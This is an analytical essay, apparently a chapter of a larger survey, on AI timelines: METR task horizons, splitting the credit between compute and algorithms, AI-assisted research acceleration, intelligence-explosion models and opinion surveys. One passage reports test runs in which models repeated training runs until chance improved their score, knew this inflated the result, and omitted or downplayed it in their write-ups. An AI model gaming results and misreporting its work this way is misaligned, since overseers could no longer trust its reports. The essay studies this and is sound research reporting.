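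Greg Brockman of OpenAI took the opposite position in 2026, saying he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer but would still be "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and oddly poor at others. He argued that better pre-training helps every later stage, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns from trial and error. He also said that new releases had gone from doing about 20 per cent of a person's tasks to 80 per cent. There is no agreed way to measure those percentages, and the remaining fifth may take longer than the rest. Marcus thinks the plan was mistaken from the start, because the mind has different parts that work in different ways and one design would have to imitate them all.

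### How long a job can a model finish?

METR's measurements test these claims better than anyone's impression of a new release. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. For each model it then fits a curve to the probability of success p on a task that takes a person time t, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the last figure comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

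| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5 disappointed many people but was close to that trend. METR had first estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year* explains that a revision in early 2026 found much faster growth since 2024, about tenfold a year. The post forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only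 while it was a small part of total spending.

Even Ajeya Cotra, a professional forecaster, underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who had since joined METR, predicted that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this much too conservative, though she did not take the exact figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements had taken people eight hours or less.

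Marcus objected to the 50 per cent threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), writing that reliability was the main problem with these systems and that the graph did not address it. The figures support him. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks of nearly five hours, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes or less. Fitting the curve to both numbers and extending it to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable because it lies far outside the useful range of the data, but it does show how much the five-hour figure leaves out about reliability.

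The same two numbers count against LeCun's model of accumulating errors. If the chance of failure were constant at each step, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but it is less than a tenth. The AI model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones, so the kind of task matters as well as its length. Errors at each step also did not stop the horizon from growing.

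In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin attacked the measurement itself. METR had acknowledged that a computer could mark every task, that no task involved dealing with other agents, and that few tasks carried a penalty for a single mistake. Witkin added that the people whose times served as the human baseline were a very small and biased sample. If they all took twice as long as typical programmers, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The artificiality of the tasks is a more serious fault, because performance on real work might grow more slowly.

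METR tried to address this in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. They designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, and graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a quick, definite verdict on each attempt, which a computer can give for code but nobody can give for a new research direction.

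Companies' records of their own work show how large the difference is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In one breakdown, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If each range is treated as a single length near its middle, fitting METR's curve gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is far below the 16 hours METR had measured by May, but the horizon still doubled about every five months.

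Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work was widening. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The rough fit is consistent with this, giving about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, though it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those in the published ranges. Agents were therefore finishing more of the long tasks without becoming much more dependable on the short ones. That helps someone who can check the results, but replacing that person requires more dependable agents.

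### Slower and more uneven

By then many informed sceptics had stopped predicting that progress would stall. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expected AI to transform the economy over decades, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their essay of April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguished between inventing a method, building products, getting people to adopt them, and changing organisations to use them well, and argued that each stage moves at its own pace. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers instead of just replacing the steam engine.

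A rising METR graph doesn't refute this argument, which concerns what happens after a model can do a task. Genewein and colleagues list it as an open possibility. The argument is weaker if AI can also do the work of adoption, or if new firms can organise around AI from the start and take customers from old ones. Commenting on METR's update, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

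In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams named this kind of doubt "responsible AI scepticism". *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) describes the view that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become far more capable than any person, and transform the world shortly afterwards. Responsible sceptics reject this timetable. They start from the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual. They don't call models parrots, deny what models can already do, or suppose that the mind contains something no machine could copy.

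Williams shares much of this scepticism but thinks the sceptics concede a great deal. He knows of no decisive argument for their view, so they must accept that the people they doubt may also be right about speed. Marcus and LeCun concede less, since they still think language models are the wrong route. But Williams and the believers disagree mostly about timing and degree. Someone who now expects machines to do most intellectual work by 2045, and considers that slow, would have been among the optimists in the Slashdot threads of 2008.

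## How much of the progress came from chips and how much from algorithms

In 1976 Moravec thought AI lacked computing power and McCarthy thought it lacked ideas, but neither could measure how much each factor had contributed to progress. Half a century later, researchers have records of how much computing power was used to train many models and how well those models did on tests. They can use these records to estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, and they credit most of the rest to algorithmic progress.

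### Dividing thirtyfold growth

Because effective compute is a product, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit between training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows by a factor h in a year and efficiency by a factor s, the share due to computing is

ln h / (ln h + ln s).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (h = 5). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year (s ≈ 6). Together, these rates make effective compute grow about thirtyfold a year, with computing supplying about 47 per cent of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

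Most of that 47 per cent came from bigger budgets. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, so the computing a dollar bought grew about 1.4-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale, cheaper computing supplied about a tenth of the growth, higher spending a little over a third, and better algorithms the remaining half. The hardware optimists of 1998 and 2005 had based their forecasts on cheaper computing, the smallest of the three sources.

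The split changes a good deal with the estimate of s:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to computing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 100% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% |
| 9-fold | 45-fold | 42% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 29% |

The threefold row matches an earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which put the total gain from algorithms at about twenty-thousandfold over nine years, or threefold a year. They thought growth in computing power had probably contributed more than algorithms to recent gains.

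### Estimating the efficiency of an algorithm

Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho and colleagues got round this by combining 1,324 scores that 179 models had obtained on 38 tests. They assumed that each model has a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

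where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent and α sets how steep it is for that test. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that fit all the scores best, so two models can be compared even if nobody gave them the same test.

To separate computing from algorithms, they wrote

C = k ln F + b.

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises when F grows, and b is the quality of the training recipe, which covers methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a family come from compute. The average k was 0.168. At a fixed amount of compute, the best models improved by 0.297 units a year, the same gain as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168),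 or about 6.

The least certain part of the estimate is k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives k = 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With the average k, that difference is equivalent to 520 times as much training compute, but it could be 190 times or 6,300 times, depending on which family's k is used.

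The formula also puts everything except training compute into b. A reasoning model that writes thousands of words before answering uses a lot of extra computing, but none of it counts in F. The estimate therefore attributes the model's higher score to better algorithms, even though some of the gain came from hardware.

### Improvements that need a large computer

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, but said they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed the main inventions of 2012 to 2023 from small models, one at a time, to measure how much each improved efficiency. Together, the inventions explained less than a tenfold gain, whereas earlier estimates had put the total for the period at about 22,000-fold.

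Much of the missing gain came from the transformer. In experiments with transformers and LSTMs, the networks that had previously led in language, at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The ratio keeps growing as the target gets harder because the two networks follow scaling laws with different exponents. The part of the loss above the floor falls as A/C^α for the transformer and as B/C^β for the LSTM, where C is the amount of computing and β is smaller than α. Changes of optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, and later refinements to the transformer were worth about the same at every size.

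This makes the division of credit partly arbitrary. Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM on a small computer to a transformer on one 100 times as powerful. The transformer is worth a factor of 8 on the small computer and 29 on the large one, so the total gain is 100 × 29, or 2,900. If the larger computer is counted first, it contributes a factor of 100, which is 58 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the transformer is counted first, it contributes a factor of 8, leaving about 360 for the computer, or 74 per cent. Neither order is more correct, and the same ambiguity applies to other methods that keep improving with more computing, which are the kind Sutton advises researchers to prefer.

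### What the companies disclosed

In late 2026 two companies released figures that outsiders had only been able to guess at. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training losses of its models and proposed a shared limit on them as a way to control the pace of AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared the losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines test scores by the method of Ho and colleagues. IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives these figures:

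| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, although its underlying model predicts text almost equally well. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of the others but scores well below o3. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet released in 2024 and early 2025, the score rose from 130 to 140 while text prediction barely changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training done after pre-training, and that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

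According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, though each earlier GPT had used far more than its predecessor. One reason was a shortage of chips. A training run a hundred times as large as that of GPT-4.5's predecessor would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The other was that reinforcement learning had become a more efficient way to use computing power to improve a model's abilities.

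Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ FLOP, many with much less, and that public estimates had usually been too high. He thought algorithmic progress had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. The compute figures support his view, since 10²⁶ FLOP is only five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. By the average k, a model as capable as GPT-5 needs 520 times GPT-4's effective compute. If a company trained such a model with under 10²⁶ FLOP, the extra computing power would account for at most a quarter of the gain.

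That is true only of the final training run. A laboratory can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation, and the small model's total leaves out the computing that went into the larger one. (Ho and colleagues excluded such models when they estimated algorithmic progress.) The total also leaves out the experiments in which researchers found the better recipe. Kaplan himself called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with his other claim if computing matters largely because it helps researchers find better algorithms.

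### Chinese laboratories with fewer chips

American export controls provide a rough natural experiment. Since October 2022 the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, trained on 2,048 H800s, versions of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first rules. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula C = 6ND its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That was about a sixth as much as the original GPT-4 took, yet V3 was a better model. Efficiency had therefore improved at least sixfold in 21 months, or 2.8-fold a year.

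Some of this efficiency may have come from distillation, which lets a laboratory benefit from computing that somebody else paid for. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. It also quoted two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle this.

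Chinese companies also had more chips than one would expect under the controls, because they had stockpiled some and rented others in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the United States extended its licensing rules to those data centres. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips in foreign data centres. The forecast comes from a company with an interest in the rules, but if it is right, good algorithms let a laboratory keep developing models with fewer chips, though much more slowly.

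The remaining lag is small. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson found that the best downloadable models, which are mostly Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, it grows about threefold in four months. The controls may have reduced Chinese laboratories' supply of chips by a much larger factor, and published research, their own inventions and distillation may have made up the difference.

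### Twice as fast at Anthropic

If missing software is the main obstacle, as sceptics have said since McCarthy, AI might now help to write it. METR looked for evidence of this during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

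On Anthropic's capability index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

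The estimate has several weaknesses. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae also reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The method can also mistake noise for a change of pace. When Ho and colleagues tested their procedure for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. METR had better evidence than that procedure used, including the scores of unreleased models, but outsiders have not seen most of it.

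Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company removed that evidence because publishing exactly what drove the speed-up could give other companies "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A published description could help a rival copy a method but would not supply it with chips, so his explanation fits METR's view that something other than computing power was responsible.

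The staff reported a much bigger effect in informal polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they said that on average they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would have been without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight. Even if the figure were accurate for individuals, the company would not speed up as much, because the work that AI does not speed up would soon take most of the time. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only ten times as fast.

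### An invention to rediscover

Most of the help METR saw came from AI working as an assistant. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether a model could do a whole research project by itself. Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. They compared each result with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

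By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal running time the part that followed the rules achieved 15 per cent. The method also seems to be a copy of older ones. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning records show they recognised that this would inflate the result. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out.

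Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. This suggests that coming up with the idea is only part of the difficulty.

SDPO is only one invention, so the sample is small, and it is a severe standard because people publish their successes and discard most of their failures. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might not have matched it either. But the result shows how a company could use AI to speed up its research considerably while still depending on people to choose the ideas and check the results. That dependence may be changing quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic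 in which the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

### Would the process feed itself?

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked what would happen if AI took over all of that work. They calculated that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This applies Shulman and Sandberg's idea of surplus hardware to AI research. The artificial researchers would improve the software, which would let the same computers run more and better researchers.

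*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the equation behind their forecast:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

A is the level of the software and E the research effort. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find faster, and a smaller λ means that extra researchers duplicate more of one another's work. After full automation, effort is proportional to the software, so E = kA, and the growth rate of A is

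g = k^λ · A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as the software improves if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, and slows if r is less than 1. In the Slashdot argument of 2008, Goaway had to invent a figure for the rate at which gains shrink, but Chan and colleagues had estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on data from three fields of AI research. They calculated that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half.

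The second condition is demanding. In this equation the growth rate rises tenfold after a time 0.9/((λ−β)g₀), where g₀ is its starting value, and becomes infinite at 1/((λ−β)g₀). If the tenfold increase takes eighteen months, the growth rate becomes infinite two months later. Some limit must therefore stop the acceleration, and the equation cannot show whether that would happen before or after the tenfold increase. Chan and colleagues discuss several possible limits, including tasks that resist automation and training runs that last three months or more.

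The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the process could sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as current data suggest, even if AI worked without people. He still expects very rapid progress and says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

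Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a conclusion between the two. In his model, AI must take over more research tasks and also do each one with less computing, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. He ran simulations with the amount of computing and the number of people held fixed, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from ranges based on recent data. The process sustained itself in 49 per cent of them. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency mattered more than all the other uncertainties combined. Ho and colleagues could only narrow a closely related rate to a factor of between 1 and 50 a year, so the data hardly allow a more confident forecast than one near 50 per cent.

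### Computing for experiments

Researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and large tests need large computers. Hanson had raised this in 1998, when he told Moravec that his model lacked a function relating successful trials to machines and people. The form of that function decides how much a million artificial researchers could do. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. If labour can partly replace computing, research output might be

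√(L·K),

and a million times as much labour gives a thousand times as much output. If each is of little use without the other, it might be

2LK / (L + K),

and then the same increase in labour only doubles the output.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are enough, computing is much less of an obstacle. In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, described by OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing to keep their best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40 per cent of the team's staff. This suggests the researchers value a given share of their computing more than the same share of their colleagues, at least while they have the agents.

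Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size, so anyone who had compared the two at one small size would have greatly underestimated the transformer. An AI system doing research with only small tests could make the same mistake about the next important design. But Gundlach and colleagues found this trend by training a series of models that were small by current standards. Researchers can therefore use small experiments to learn which methods will improve most with size, if they compare results across several sizes and the trends continue in a straight line beyond the largest model tested.

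## What the public and online forums have believed

Pollsters ask Americans whether they like AI far more often than they ask when it will match human abilities. Comparable figures over many years are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). In surveys that ask for dates, the typical American expects AGI much sooner than the typical AI researcher does.

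### Within two years

*High-level machine intelligence*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes a 2018 survey in which 2,000 Americans estimated the chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median answers were 54 per cent by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. When GovAI combined the answers by a method others had used for AI researchers, the public's date for an even chance was 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

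The researchers had forecast a harder milestone, machines that beat everyone at everything. GovAI doubted that this difference explained a 35-year gap in predicted dates, because a pilot survey had also produced early dates. But the pilot question was about machines as capable as an average person, so it did not test whether the harder definition would produce later dates.

The form may have caused some of the gap. People who have no idea whether something will happen often answer 50 per cent. If the first date they are asked about is ten years away, that answer puts their even-odds date ten years away, whatever they think about AI. A median of 54 per cent is close to what such guessing would produce.

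Later surveys found that people expected even shorter waits. The Sentience Institute, a research group interested in the moral status of AI, runs a repeated survey called AIMS. In the 2023 wave, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median American expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. These answers are hard to reconcile, since most definitions treat AGI and human-level AI as nearly the same thing. Many respondents were probably reacting to unfamiliar terms.

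Survey results also depend on who is asked. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative*, put the late 2024 questions to 1,099 people from panels matched to the census and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. The two groups differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. In the matched sample, 17 per cent thought that sentient AI already existed, compared with 11 per cent on Prolific, where people had much more experience of AI.

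The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. In the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49 per cent expected expert-level AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that respondents, including any who had never considered the matter, first read that several large companies were working on expert-level AI and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. The first answer option was "already exists", so the 49 per cent who expected expert-level AI within two years probably includes people who thought ChatGPT qualified.

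### The same public on particular kinds of work

Americans are much more sceptical when asked about specific kinds of work. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults in the spring how AI compared with professionals at 22 kinds of work, and how it would compare in ten years. The table shows the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better.

| Kind of work | Better now | Better in ten years |
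|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Averaged over all 22, the share rises from 19 to 23 per cent, so most people expected a decade of development to change very little. Yet in the same poll, 10 per cent said AI was already more intelligent than people, another 44 per cent thought it likely to become so eventually, and only 27 per cent thought it unlikely.

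People also rate AI generously when asked a general question about "thinking". In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, respondents compared AI's thinking ability with that of 13 public figures and with their own. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more people placed above AI than below it.

The same pattern appears in forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of the public expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, but eight-hour tasks only in 2037. That increase is 1.4 doublings, or about one every seven years. METR had measured one every few months, though mostly at 50 per cent success. People who expected such slow progress can't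 also have expected AGI in two years, unless by AGI they meant something much less capable than the researchers did.

The public is sceptical about dates in that it expects slow progress at actual jobs. It has also grown more worried about AI, while its expectations of what AI will be able to do have stayed about the same. YouGov (2024) found that 14 per cent thought AI was already smarter than people and 44 per cent thought it was likely to become so. Neither figure rose over the next two years, despite rapid progress in AI. Public First, a polling company, found that 55 per cent of Americans expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 per cent a year earlier. Between the two YouGov polls, the share who were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 39 to 45 per cent. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities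 rose faster, from 56 to 70 per cent in a year (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

People can have most of these worries without believing in AGI. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 63 per cent were very concerned about fake video and audio, which existing systems could make, and 18 per cent were very concerned about human extinction. By May, 71 per cent of respondents in another YouGov poll said AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

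### Researchers and the wording of the question

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. They asked them when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked the same question about every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
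| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, a period that included AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. It then moved thirteen years earlier in a little over a year. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys, and seems to have changed more researchers' minds than the scaling laws had.

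The columns are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Slow adoption cannot explain the 69-year gap in 2023, since both questions asked what would be feasible. The gap must come largely from what the two wordings made researchers think of. Researchers answering the second question had first considered particular occupations, and like the public, they became more cautious when they pictured real jobs.

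The wording of each question has a smaller effect. AI Impacts (2022) used two forms, one asking how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the other asking how likely the machines were in 10, 20 and 40 years. Researchers' answers tend to imply later dates when the form supplies the years, although both forms should produce the same curve. Answers also vary with where researchers studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it to take 30 years for machines to be able to do every task, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74.

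The problem affects estimates of risk as well as dates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when they answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". These medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so neither is good evidence of a settled belief.

The institute's newer panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with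 a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75 per cent chance before 2065.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI more likely than not. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives

- 20 per cent by 2039,
- 40 per cent by 2050, and
- 60 per cent by 2065,

so the chance passes one half in about 2057. (Multiplying two medians is only a rough guide to what any one expert thinks.) That is later than the researchers' 2047, although the new definition is easier to meet. The panel has different members, and it was forecasting its own agreement, which could come years after the machine. The AAAI survey of 2025, which gave no dates, cannot settle which group is more typical.

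People who answer a survey because they follow AI closely give very different dates. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the volunteers expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI compared them to junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. A poll that Bostrom relied on in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had the opposite problem, a narrow choice of experts. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised.

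### Discontent on Hacker News

Nobody polled Hacker News users about AGI over the years, but their old comments survive. *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN* (easygenes, 2026), an April Fools' project, used a language model to score the site's top posts and their top comments back to 2010 for "disgruntled AI pessimism", making over 300,000 judgments. The scores roughly doubled every year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, rising about tenfold to a record in the spring of 2026.

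The rise in measured pessimism does not show that readers had stopped believing in AGI. A programmer who writes bitterly that AI will take every programming job by 2028 would get a high score without being a sceptic, while someone who cheerfully explains that language models are useful tools and that AGI is a century away would get a low one. If more people came to share the programmer's view, the fall in scepticism would raise measured pessimism.

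Hacker News readers are also negative about most subjects. Dubach's *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform* used software to classify the tone of 32,000 posts and 340,000 comments, and nearly 65 per cent were rated negative, whatever their subject. Criticism of technology counted as negative, and Dubach acknowledged that the software might apply that label too often. Negative posts averaged 35.6 points, against 28 for all posts, so a study of top posts will over-represent them. Measuring scepticism would require picking out the comments that make a claim about when AGI will arrive and recording the dates.

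The Effective Altruism Forum is the discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about AI. But a poll that requires a date leaves out some sceptics. One participant in *Quick polls on AI timelines* thought people would probably invent AGI eventually, but had no idea how anyone could choose a median year. The same person also cited an estimate of the computing power needed to rival the brain as a reason for doubt. Moravec had based his optimism on an estimate of the same quantity.

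### A forecast for 1 January 2030

In April 2025 a member of that forum flatly predicted that AGI would not exist on 1 January 2030 and would still not be imminent. Some of the dozen or so reasons were familiar, such as failed forecasts and the need for fundamental discoveries. The member also argued that stock prices did not seem to reflect an expectation of AGI within five years, and that AI had had little visible effect on the productivity of the firms that used it. When a reader pointed to OpenAI's fast-growing revenue, the member replied that the test was whether customers made more profit, since people also pay for entertainment. That is a reasonable test of usefulness, though firms can take years to profit from a tool that already works.

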